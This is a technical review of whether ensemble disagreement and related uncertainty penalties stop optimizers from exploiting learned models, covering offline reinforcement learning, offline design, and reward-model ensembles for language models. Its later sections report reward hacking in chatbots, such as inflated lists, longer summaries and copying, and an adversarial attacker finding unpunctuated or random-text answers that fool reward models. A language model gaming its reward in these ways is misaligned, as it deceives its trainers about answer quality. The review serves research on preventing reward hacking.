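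Real prediction errors are a much rougher guide, and they partly reflected formatting. The prompts required the final answer in a particular format. In one case, the answer the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems most answers contain the right result but some break the format, and that the penalty filters those out. A simple format check might have produced some of the same gain.

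The choice of features also matters. When the predictor had to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of caution in the same test. This supports using the reward model's features to measure unfamiliarity.

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified setting, but the proof assumes different training data from the experiments. In the proof, the predictor trains only on data that vary in ways the reward model judges correctly, so its errors show how far a candidate departs from those data. In the experiments, it trains on the generator's own answers, including the kinds that the reward model overrates. The method then depends on the predictor learning common patterns better than rare ones, because a predictor that reproduced the features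 of every answer perfectly would leave nothing to penalize. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately but gave lower final accuracies (78.4% to 80.2%) than simpler ones (81.3% to 82.2%).

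## Does ensemble disagreement stop an optimizer from exploiting a learned model of the world?

The caution method penalizes answers that an extra network fails to predict. A more common penalty uses the disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained models. The search maximizes

mean prediction − λ × spread

where the spread is usually the standard deviation of the members' predictions, and λ sets the cost of disagreement.

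Suppose an optimizer scores each design by its mean prediction minus λ times the ensemble's spread. Design A has a mean of 10 and a spread of 0.5, while design B has a mean of 14 and a spread of 5. With λ = 1, A wins by 9.5 to 9, but B wins if λ is below about 0.89. Now suppose B is a poor design that every ensemble member overrates in the same way, so its spread is also 0.5. With λ = 1, B then wins by 13.5 to 9.5, and no value of λ changes the result.

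### Where the disagreement comes from

The members of an ensemble often have the same architecture and training data, and differ only in their random initial weights. Training moves every member's predictions to the correct values at the training inputs, so the members agree there. It changes predictions less at inputs unlike the training data, so more of the initial disagreement remains.

For extremely wide networks, theory gives a formula. With a single training input x₁ and its correct value y, the trained network's prediction at x is

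f₀(x) + c × [y − f₀(x₁)]

where f₀ is the network before training, and c measures how similarly the network treats x and x₁. Suppose y is 5 and two members start at 1 and −1 for the training input. After training, both predict 5 there. At a nearby input where c is 0.9 and the members start at 1.1 and −0.9, they end at 4.7 and 4.5. At a distant input where c is 0.1 and they start at 3 and −2, they end at 3.4 and −1.4.

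The correct value adds c × y to every member's prediction, so it doesn't affect the spread. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) derives a more general formula for networks that predict long-term reward, and the penalty term in that formula doesn't include the recorded rewards either. For very wide networks, disagreement therefore depends only on how an input relates to the training inputs, so it can't be used to detect that the true function does something unexpected at that input.

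Ensemble members can share an error much larger than their disagreement. In the earlier example, the true value is x − 0.1x³ and the data lie between 0 and 1. If one straight line fits the lower half of the data and another fits the upper half, they predict 9.8 and 8.4 at x = 10, where the true value is −90. The standard deviation of the two predictions is only 0.71, so λ would have to exceed 12 to keep the search from moving outwards. ReLU networks are more flexible than straight lines, but they also become linear far from the data.

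### Learning to act from a fixed record

Much of the research on ensemble penalties concerns offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and their results. In the model-based version, engineers fit a dynamics model to the record, and the agent practises on sequences of steps simulated by the model, called rollouts. If the model wrongly predicts that a strange movement makes a robot run faster, the agent will learn that movement, and no new experience will correct the error.

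Two methods from 2020 penalize the agent where the learned model is uncertain. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step, so the agent maximizes r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where s is the state, a is the action and u estimates the model's uncertainty. *MOReL* (2020) treats a state-action pair as unknown if any two ensemble members' predictions of the next state differ by more than a threshold. A rollout that reaches an unknown pair moves to a permanent HALT state with a large negative reward (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). MOPO's graded penalty instead allows an agent to cross an uncertain region if the reward beyond it is high enough.

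*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the penalty in MOPO-style methods typically measures ensemble disagreement. In the original MOPO, each ensemble member instead predicted an average next state and a standard deviation around it, and the penalty was the largest of these standard deviations. Members could therefore predict very different next states without incurring a large penalty, as long as they all predicted little randomness.

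Yu, Thomas and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a collection of records from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. MOPO scored higher than the same algorithm without a penalty on 11 of 12 datasets. The exception was a dataset of mixed expert and mediocre data from Hopper, a one-legged robot, on which MOPO scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 without the penalty and 111.9 for a policy that imitated the data.

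The penalty also lets an agent go beyond the recorded data where the model seems reliable. In one task, the recorded data came from a simulated cheetah running, but the new reward was for jumping while running. MOPO's average return was 4,017, more than twice that of the best recorded attempt (1,809). A detector that blocked every unfamiliar state would have prevented this improvement.

### The condition behind MOPO's guarantee

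Yu, Thomas and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty, the agent's score in the model is a lower bound on its true return. The return is the expected sum of all rewards, with the reward after t steps multiplied by γᵗ for some γ slightly below 1. Let V(s) be the true return from state s under the agent's policy. The effect of a model error at one step is

G(s, a) = average V of the next state under the model − average V of the next state in reality

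Imagine running the policy in the model for t steps and in reality from then on. With t = 0 this gives the true return, and as t increases the result approaches the return in the model. Making the switch one step later changes only one transition, which alters the expected return by γᵗ⁺¹ times the average of G at that step. Adding up these changes gives

model return − true return = γ × E[G]

Here E adds up a quantity over every step of a rollout in the model, with later steps discounted as before. Since the model return is E[r], it follows that

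true return = E[r − γG] ≥ E[r − γ|G|]

The agent can't calculate G, because V depends on the real dynamics. But if every reward is between −R and R, then V is between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). This gives

|G(s, a)| ≤ R/(1 − γ) × d(s, a)

where d is the model's error, defined as the largest gap between model and reality in the average of any function with values from −1 to 1. Finally, suppose that u(s, a) is at least d(s, a) for every state and action. With λ = γR/(1 − γ),

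true return ≥ E[r − λu]

The right-hand side is exactly what the agent maximizes, so a high penalized score guarantees a true return at least as high.

The agent also can't do much worse than a policy that stays where u is small. For any policy, the model return is at most λE[u] below the true return, and the penalty subtracts another λE[u], so the penalized score is at most 2λE[u] below the true return. Because MOPO picks the policy with the highest penalized score, the chosen policy's true return is at least that of any other policy minus the other policy's 2λE[u]. That term should be small for the policy that produced the data, since the model trained on the states that policy visited.

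The weak point is the condition that u is never smaller than the model's error. If all the ensemble's members make the same error, their spread can be zero while d is as high as 2, its maximum. Yu, Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", and *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes ensemble-based penalties as heuristic substitutes for the true bound.

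*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL that uses the largest disagreement between any two models consistent with the data. If the true dynamics are among those models, this disagreement can't be smaller than the error of any of them. A practical ensemble contains only a few of the consistent models, and they may all be far from the true dynamics.

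Even a valid bound can be too strict to use. In a deterministic simulator, a model that predicts the next state almost exactly still has d = 2. With γ = 0.99, the penalty at each step is 198 times the maximum reward. The paper also gives a bound based on the distance between the predicted and actual next states, but it requires a limit on how sharply V can change, which generally can't be verified. Engineers therefore choose λ by trial and error.

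### How closely the spread follows the error

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared several penalties with the dynamics model's true errors. In the first test, the researchers trained models on one dataset and measured their errors on data from other policies. One penalty was the ensemble standard deviation, which here combines the members' disagreement with the randomness they predict. Its rank correlation with the true error was 0.82 for HalfCheetah (the simulated cheetah) and 0.79 for Hopper.

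Their second test looked at errors that an optimizer had found. They trained policies in the model without a penalty, chose five whose returns the model greatly overestimated, and replayed the same states and actions in the true simulator. The correlation was still 0.79 for Hopper but only 0.61 for HalfCheetah. For the penalties used in MOPO and MOReL, the HalfCheetah correlations fell from 0.78 and 0.79 to 0.58. Lu and colleagues conclude that better penalties are needed to detect the errors that arise in practice. The correlations may also overstate how well the penalty works on an agent that trains against it, because these policies had no incentive to avoid a high spread.

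In the same data, the spread tracks model error more closely than it tracks distance from the training data. The ensemble standard deviation detected the worst 10% of prediction errors with an AUROC of 0.90, and the 10% of steps farthest from the data with an AUROC of 0.79. Some distant inputs had a low spread, which is useful if the model is accurate there, as it seems to have been for the jumping cheetah.

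Rare errors were hard to isolate despite the high AUROC. For the worst 1% of prediction errors, the AUROC rose to 0.93, but the average precision (the share of flagged steps that are real errors, averaged over thresholds) was only 0.25.

Performance also depended heavily on the settings. Lu and colleagues tuned the type of penalty, λ, the number of models and the length of the rollouts for each of 12 datasets, which raised the average score from 34.2 for MOPO to 65.2. The best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39.08, partly because different penalties have different scales. A developer with only a fixed dataset would struggle to choose these settings, since testing a policy normally means running it in the real environment.

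Another risk comes from training the members together. Ghasemipour and colleagues study ensembles of value functions, which predict the long-term reward of an action. A value function is trained to match a target, which is the reward for one step plus its own prediction for the next. Many algorithms give all members the same cautious target, such as the reward plus the mean of the members' predictions minus their standard deviation.

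Cautious targets can make the final estimates too high. A network may extrapolate so that lowering its prediction at one input raises its prediction at another. If caution lowers the first prediction by 2, and the second moves half as far in the opposite direction, the second rises by 1. In 221 of 1,000 simulations with random data and linear models, the intended penalty became a bonus.

If each ensemble member learns from its own predictions and the algorithm subtracts the standard deviation only at the end, the subtraction can't raise the estimate, because a standard deviation is never negative. Ghasemipour and colleagues built an algorithm this way, and it did much better than earlier methods on difficult maze tasks. Approximations that need less computation than a full ensemble of separate networks failed on the harder tasks. But even separate networks can share errors, because they learn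 from the same data.

### Supplying the true dynamics

If model errors were the main problem in offline reinforcement learning, a perfect model should solve it. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned dynamics model with the true simulator and changing nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so all the penalties become zero and the various methods become the same algorithm.

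The table gives D4RL scores for MOBILE, the strongest penalty-based method in their comparison, and for RAVL, their own method. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent, "mixed" data from all of an agent's training up to a certain level, and "medium-expert" data include an expert's attempts.

| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
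|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
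| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With the true dynamics, the penalty-based method lost more than 80% of its score on five of the nine datasets, and 22% and 31% on two others. Its scores on the remaining two, both HalfCheetah datasets, were largely unaffected.

The cause is that rollouts are short. MOPO's proof assumes that the agent trains on full-length episodes, but in practice engineers stop each rollout after a few steps, often one or five, to keep model errors from building up. Suppose a robot can move one unit along a line at each step, every recorded state is at position 0, and rollouts last two steps. The agent can reach position 2 only at the end of a rollout. To learn the value of position 1, it adds the reward for the next step to its estimate for position 2. But it never acts from position 2, so no reward corrects that estimate. If the estimate is 50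 too high, its estimate for position 1 also becomes about 50 too high, and the agent learns to head for position 2.

Sims and colleagues call such places edge-of-reach states because an agent can reach them only on the last step of a rollout, whatever policy it follows. The error can also grow. When a network raises its estimate for position 1, it tends to raise its estimate for the similar position 2, which raises the next target for position 1.

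The results fit this explanation better than model error. On one Walker2d dataset, the estimated values grew beyond 10¹⁰, although the average reward per step was 3.96 both in the learned model and in reality. Even a reward of 10 at every step gives a return of only 1,000 when γ is 0.99. In a simple two-dimensional environment with the true dynamics, the agent's performance rose, then collapsed as it ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Supplying the correct values for edge-of-reach states, just 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem.

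RAVL moves the ensemble from the dynamics model to the value function. It trains several value functions (ten for most of the D4RL datasets) and uses the lowest of their predictions in each target. The value functions disagree about edge-of-reach states because they have never been trained on those states, so the minimum is low there. RAVL did well with the true dynamics and roughly matched the best earlier methods with learned dynamics. Its value functions all share a target based on the minimum, which is the kind of target Ghasemipour and colleagues warn about, but RAVL includes a term that keeps the value functions diverse, and its scores show no obvious damage.

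Sims and colleagues argue that earlier penalties worked largely by accident, because dynamics models tend to be uncertain where edge-of-reach states are common. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance among RAVL's value functions was modest, at 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets.

Model exploitation is still a problem. Lu and colleagues found policies whose returns the model greatly overestimated. Sims and colleagues accept that model exploitation and the problem caused by short rollouts may occur together where dynamics models are less accurate than on D4RL. On tasks with camera images, Sims and colleagues kept a dynamics penalty alongside RAVL because it improved performance. But a high D4RL score is poor evidence that a disagreement penalty prevents an agent from exploiting its model, since the penalty may have been compensating for short rollouts.

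### Designing molecules, proteins and materials

Design from fixed data, as in the earlier protein example, avoids this complication because it involves no rollouts. The search adjusts a design step by step to raise its predicted score, which can be the ensemble's mean prediction or its lowest one. With two members, the lowest prediction equals the mean minus one standard deviation.

Kolli (2023), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, points out that the ensemble's minimum prediction is too high only if every member overestimates the design. With six members that each had a 10% chance of overestimating a design, all six would overestimate one design in a million if their errors were independent, but one in ten if they always made the same errors.

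Kolli also tested two rules that choose each step by how much it improves the prediction of the member that gains least. They avoid some of the oscillation that optimizing the minimum prediction can cause, but neither removes an error that all the members share. Each rule had the best average design quality of five methods on two of five tasks.

Conservative objective models take a different approach. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train a single model to give low scores wherever a search is likely to go. During training, they start from known designs and run 50 steps of the search against the current model. They then adjust the model to reduce

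½ × average squared error on the data + α × (average prediction at the searched designs − average prediction at the known designs)

The second term lowers the predictions that the search has just raised. It also raises predictions for known designs, so that the model doesn't underestimate everything. The term doesn't depend on disagreement, so it can lower a score that every member of an ensemble would overestimate. But it may also lower the score of a design that is better than the known ones.

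Trabucco and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough and some assumptions about smoothness and training hold, the model doesn't overestimate the searched designs on average, though it can still overestimate individual designs. In practice, the training procedure adjusts α to keep the gap between the two average predictions within a fixed limit, without checking those predictions against the true values.

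The comparison covered seven design tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the headline result counts only the best one. On a normalized scale, the conservative model averaged 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the ensemble mean, 0.829 for the ensemble minimum and 0.750 for a single ordinary model.

The best score among 128 designs is a sensible measure for a laboratory that can test them all, but it hides failures among the rest. When the task was to design a controller that makes Hopper run, the best design from the ensemble mean scored 1.586, while the median design scored 0.243. The table gives median scores for six of the tasks.

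| Task | Best known design | Single model | Ensemble mean | Ensemble minimum | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.386 |
| DNA that binds to a protein | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.616 | 0.645 | 0.497 |
| DNA that affects protein production | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.601 | 0.598 | 0.608 |
| Body of a four-legged robot (Ant) | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.519 |
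| Body of another robot (D'Kitty) | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.748 | 0.746 | 0.885 |
| Hopper controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.243 | 0.222 | 0.375 |

On the three robot tasks, where searching against a single model did badly, ensembles helped somewhat and the conservative model helped much more, though the median controller it produced was still far worse than the best known one. On superconductors and DNA binding, the single model already produced good designs, and the conservative model made the typical design worse. On the seventh task, fluorescent proteins, the best design from each of the four methods scored 0.864.

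The protection also depends on the search resembling the one used in training. Trabucco and colleagues run the final search for 50 steps, as in training, so that it stays in the region where they have lowered the model's predictions. A longer search, or one that starts from other designs, could leave that region.

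## Do ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking in language models?

A chatbot trained against a reward model can exploit that model's errors, much as an agent exploits a faulty dynamics model. Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises because of these errors and not because the answers improve. Ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods. Experiments since 2023 show that ensembles make reward hacking rarer and slower to appear, but they do not prevent it, because some hacks get high rewards from every member.

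### Turning several scores into one

An ensemble gives each answer several scores, which the system has to combine. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

- the mean score
- the worst case, which is the lowest score
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the cost of disagreement

Suppose five reward models score answer A at 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and answer B at 4.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. One model greatly overrates B, so B has the higher mean, 1.2 against 1.0. The worst-case rule, which uses the lowest score, ranks A higher, 0.8 against 0.4. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean, with λ = 0.5, also ranks A higher, 0.99 against 0.22. But the worst-case rule rejects a good answer if a single model underrates it.

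Both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning use the combined score R in place of a single reward. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot then receives

R(q, a) − β log[π(a|q) / π₀(a|q)]

for giving answer a to prompt q. Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original chatbots assign to the answer, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. This penalty discourages any answer that has become more likely since training began, even if every reward model is right about it. A penalty on disagreement discourages answers that the reward models score differently, even if the original chatbot often gave them.

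The worst-case and variance rules make sense only if the members' scores are comparable. Reward models learn from pairs of answers, which determine only the difference between two scores. A model could subtract 10 from its scores for every answer to a prompt without affecting its training loss. It would then give the lowest score to every answer to that prompt, and the worst-case rule would ignore the other members. To avoid this, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

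### Good results with simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, using a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the chatbot had 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models in the main experiments had only 44 million. The gold model chose the better of two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. Because human annotators often disagree, the team also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels wrong. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data. They differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

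With best-of-n sampling, the two conservative rules (worst case and mean minus variance) showed no overoptimization, even with 12,500 candidates. Averaging the ensemble's scores led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single proxy.

The conservative rules were less effective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the chatbot in many small steps. Without a KL penalty, they reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, twenty times as much, which lowered the gold score significantly.

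One likely reason for the difference is that PPO, unlike best-of-n, has no fixed limit on how much more likely it can make an answer, so it can keep moving towards answers that all five proxies overrate.

The disagreement penalty did lead the chatbot to avoid answers on which the proxies disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance among the proxies grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the chatbot trained on the mean, but rose by only about 20% when the reward included the penalty.

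The proxies in these experiments may have shared few errors, because labels reversed at random do not favour any particular kind of answer. Human annotators, however, may consistently prefer one kind, such as longer answers, and all the proxies would learn that preference.

### Different pretraining helps more than different fine-tuning

Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, which gave 25 for each task and size.

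On held-out data similar to the training data, these models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points for summaries of Reddit posts. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further, especially between models with different pretraining. Novelty detection requires this pattern, in which models agree on familiar answers and diverge as the optimizer moves away from them.

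Reward models that shared a pretrained model diverged less, and they tended to overrate each other's top choices. The team therefore compared ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles of five that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Each model had 3 billion parameters, and each ensemble used its members' mean score for best-of-n sampling. Summaries chosen by the ensembles with different pretraining seeds beat ordinary ones 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for the average single model.

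A larger reward model scored the language model's outputs. During reinforcement learning, these scores often fell as the training reward rose, a sign of reward hacking. This happened most with single reward models. It also happened in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles, but pretraining ensembles showed it only when their members were the smallest size.

Even the evaluation with the larger reward model may understate reward hacking, because that model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and could share their errors. The team found more reward hacking when they used PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those data, as the evaluator.

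The choice of rule for combining the reward models' scores mattered little. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the worst-case rule generally did worse than the others. Conservative rules came out slightly ahead only with smaller reward models on the Reddit task. That may help explain why they did so well in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, whose main proxies were even smaller.

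### Hacks that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five changes in the chatbot's behaviour that ensembles with different pretraining had failed to stop.

When the reward was for helpfulness, roughly 50% of the chatbot's answers were lists after training, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. When the reward was for the quality of summaries of Reddit posts, training doubled both the length of the summaries and a measure of how much they copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences.

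The other two hacks appeared when the reward was for factual accuracy in news summaries. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer specific claims is less likely to contain an error. Ensembles helped little on this task, and varying the pretraining seed was hardly better than varying the fine-tuning seed.

In each case, training against a single member of the ensemble had a similar effect. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can err in the same direction. They recommend methods that explicitly measure distance from the preference data. Yu and colleagues' caution penalty is closer to this because it doesn't rely on disagreement between ensemble members.

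However, some of these hacks would not be detectable from distance alone. If 8% of the training answers are lists, a single list is ordinary, so the rise to 50% is obvious only in a batch of answers.

### What averaging keeps and disagreement measures

In an August 2026 preprint, Afrin and Shihab explain these failures geometrically. Suppose judge j gives an answer of true quality q a score of q + eⱼ, where eⱼ is the judge's error. With five judges, the errors form a five-dimensional vector. One part of this vector points along (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), where every judge makes the same error. The rest is at right angles to it, so its entries sum to zero. Averaging the scores cancels only the second part, and disagreement among the judges depends only on that part.

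Suppose each judge's error has a variance of 1, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6. One way to produce this is to write each error as c + uⱼ, where c is a shared error with variance 0.6 and uⱼ is an independent individual error with variance 0.4. Averaging five judges leaves c unchanged and divides the variance of the individual errors by five, so the mean's error has a variance of

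0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68

The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the five scores around their mean, is

4/5 × 0.4 = 0.32

For J judges with correlation ρ, the mean's error is 1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ and the disagreement is (1 − 1/J)(1 − ρ). The two always add up to 1. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose mean would be equally accurate, and it equals J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). For five judges and a correlation of 0.6, it is 5/3.4, or about 1.47.

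| Judges | Correlation of errors | Variance of the mean's error | Effective number of judges | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.47 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.66 | 0.40 |

When the correlation between judges' errors is 0.6, adding judges hardly helps, since even 100 of them reduce error only as much as 1.66 independent judges would. The limit on the error best-of-n can collect is proportional to the standard deviation of the error in the judges' mean score. With five judges, this limit is 18% lower than with one judge, compared with 55% lower if their errors were independent.

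The table also shows that low disagreement can be a bad sign. Among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one whose members disagree least on average has the least accurate mean. A disagreement penalty responds to the members' individual errors. Averaging has already cut the contribution of those errors from 0.40 to 0.08, while the shared error still contributes 0.60. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that the plain mean did about as well as the more elaborate rules.

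A penalty can still help if answers with large shared errors also tend to have large individual errors. That is plausible for very strange answers, but the judges' scores can't confirm it.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove this in a few lines. Let h be any function of the answer whose average over the candidates is zero. Now suppose that the true quality is q + h instead of q, and that each judge's error is eⱼ − h instead of eⱼ. Judge j's score is then

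(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ

which is the same as before. Every statistic based on the scores, including disagreement, is therefore also the same, although the shared error has changed by h. If all the judges give lists an extra point, for example, lists may really be better or all the judges may be wrong. Nothing in the scores can distinguish these cases without a further assumption.

Distinguishing them takes an outside measure of quality, such as human judgement or a program that checks answers. Subtracting this measure from a judge's score gives an estimate of the judge's error. But if the outside measure has random errors, they affect every judge's estimate equally and look exactly like errors the judges share. In the example with five judges, an outside measure with an error variance of 0.5 would raise the apparent variance of the mean's error from 0.68 to 1.18 and leave disagreement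 unchanged.

Two outside measures solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Engineers estimate the mean's error once with each measure and compute the covariance of the two estimates. The measures' random errors cancel on average, which leaves 0.68. In a simulation, this method came within 0.002 of the true value, 0.625.

Independent outside measures are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no program can check the answer. On those prompts, the models did not tend to agree on which answers were better.

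### Tests with real judges

In one experiment with real models, Afrin and Shihab formed a panel of four judges from three model families and measured their errors against a held-out judge from a fourth family. The effective number of judges was only about 1.5. Random errors in the held-out judge would bias this estimate downwards, and errors it shares with the panel would bias it upwards.

Using a panel of judges instead of a single judge reduced exaggerated scores more than it improved the choice of answers. For one generator, when the panel chose the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, the winner's score exceeded its measured quality by 0.80, compared with 1.19 for a single judge. The quality gap between the winner and the best available candidate fell only from 1.80 to 1.62.

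A second experiment used five judges to choose among candidate answers to school maths problems, and the answers were checked exactly. Averaging the five judges' scores led to a correct choice on 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct candidate. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The worst-case rule and an uncertainty penalty each reached 10.8%, but their difference from averaging was well within the margin of error.

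The geometric argument follows from simple algebra and holds regardless of these results. The measurements are more tentative because they come from a recent preprint, use small generators, and include an exact check on only one task.

### How well disagreement predicts error

Disagreement between ensemble members would be more useful if it closely tracked the size of the error. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether it does in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned each member from the same pretrained model, giving each a new random output layer and a different random selection of the data.

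In the first test, the ensemble chose 4,096 pairs of summaries for people to label. Choosing the pairs its members disagreed on most produced a reward model no more accurate than choosing pairs at random. In earlier work on robots and Atari games, a similar method had helped in about three quarters of tasks.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" on all the human labels and used its predictions to label data for new ensembles. This let them compare the disagreement within each ensemble with its error relative to the oracle. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42. They equate a correlation of 0.36 with explaining 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because all came from a single pretrained model, and the later results on pretraining seeds support this.

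They also speculated that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. A larger ensemble measures disagreement more precisely, but it can't reveal an error that every member inherits from the pretrained model.

The link between disagreement and quality may be stronger for extreme answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared the disagreement between two reward models with the score from a gold model. For ordinary answers the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. For answers from a model trained to make the two disagree, it was −0.70. This stronger correlation is partly a result of how the answers were produced, because the model was trained to find answers that the first reward model scored highly and the second scored low. High disagreement then mostly means a low score from the second model, which is itself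 some evidence of poor quality.

Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing disagreement throughout training may add noise, and that it is better to use high disagreement to find bad answers.

### Attempts to do better

Their own method does this by training an attacker, a language model whose reward for each answer is R₁ − λR₂. R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is usually above 1. The attacker receives this reward only if R₁ is higher than the average score for ordinary answers, and otherwise receives a lower one.

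The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. The models gave high scores to answers without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle. In a test with a gold model, for every prompt the attacker found an answer that the target reward model rated above average and the gold model rated extremely low. Training a chatbot against the target for too long produced such answers for only 1.3% of prompts.

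The team then added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Bukharin and colleagues report that they could train chatbots against the new reward models for three times as many steps without reward hacking. But the attacker is not rewarded for finding an answer that both reward models overrate, so this method cannot find errors they share.

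*RewardUQ* compares several methods for estimating uncertainty, including ensembles of small networks on top of one language model. Each method gives an answer a range of plausible rewards, and a comparison between two answers counts as confident if their ranges don't overlap. A good method makes many confident comparisons that are right and few that are wrong. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most, and *RewardUQ* recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. However, all members of an ensemble would then inherit that model's errors.

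Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives a reward less weight when value functions disagree strongly or when the annotators who rated the action do. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but the experiments used simple grid worlds, simulated robots and artificial annotators, not language models. The method assumes that the expected error in the reward stays below a limit that rises with both kinds of disagreement. The discount protects well only if this limit is low when there is little disagreement of either kind, and a bias shared by all the annotators would break that condition.

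Computing time is another obstacle, since every member of an ensemble has to score every answer. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, copy parts of one language model into eight "experts", train them together on preference data, and then merge them into a single reward model by taking a weighted average of their parameters. With a language model of 1.1 billion parameters, the merged model was as fast as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took four times as long. Training the merged model took about two hours, compared with one for an ordinary reward model and four for the ensemble.

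Fu and Xue trained chatbots against each kind of reward model and had GPT-4.1 nano compare their answers. The table gives the results for the best version of the merged model, in percent.

| Merged model against | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 36.4 | 42.3 | 21.3 |
| Ensemble, mean | 22.0 | 60.4 | 17.6 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 28.3 | 60.2 | 11.5 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 23.9 | 62.4 | 13.7 |

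Another version, which used fewer experts at a time during training, lost to the mean ensemble more often than it won. The gold score still declined after its peak, though much less than with a single reward model. Fu and Xue's gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it was used to check, so it may have missed errors they shared. Merging also leaves only one score per answer, so there is no disagreement to monitor or penalize.

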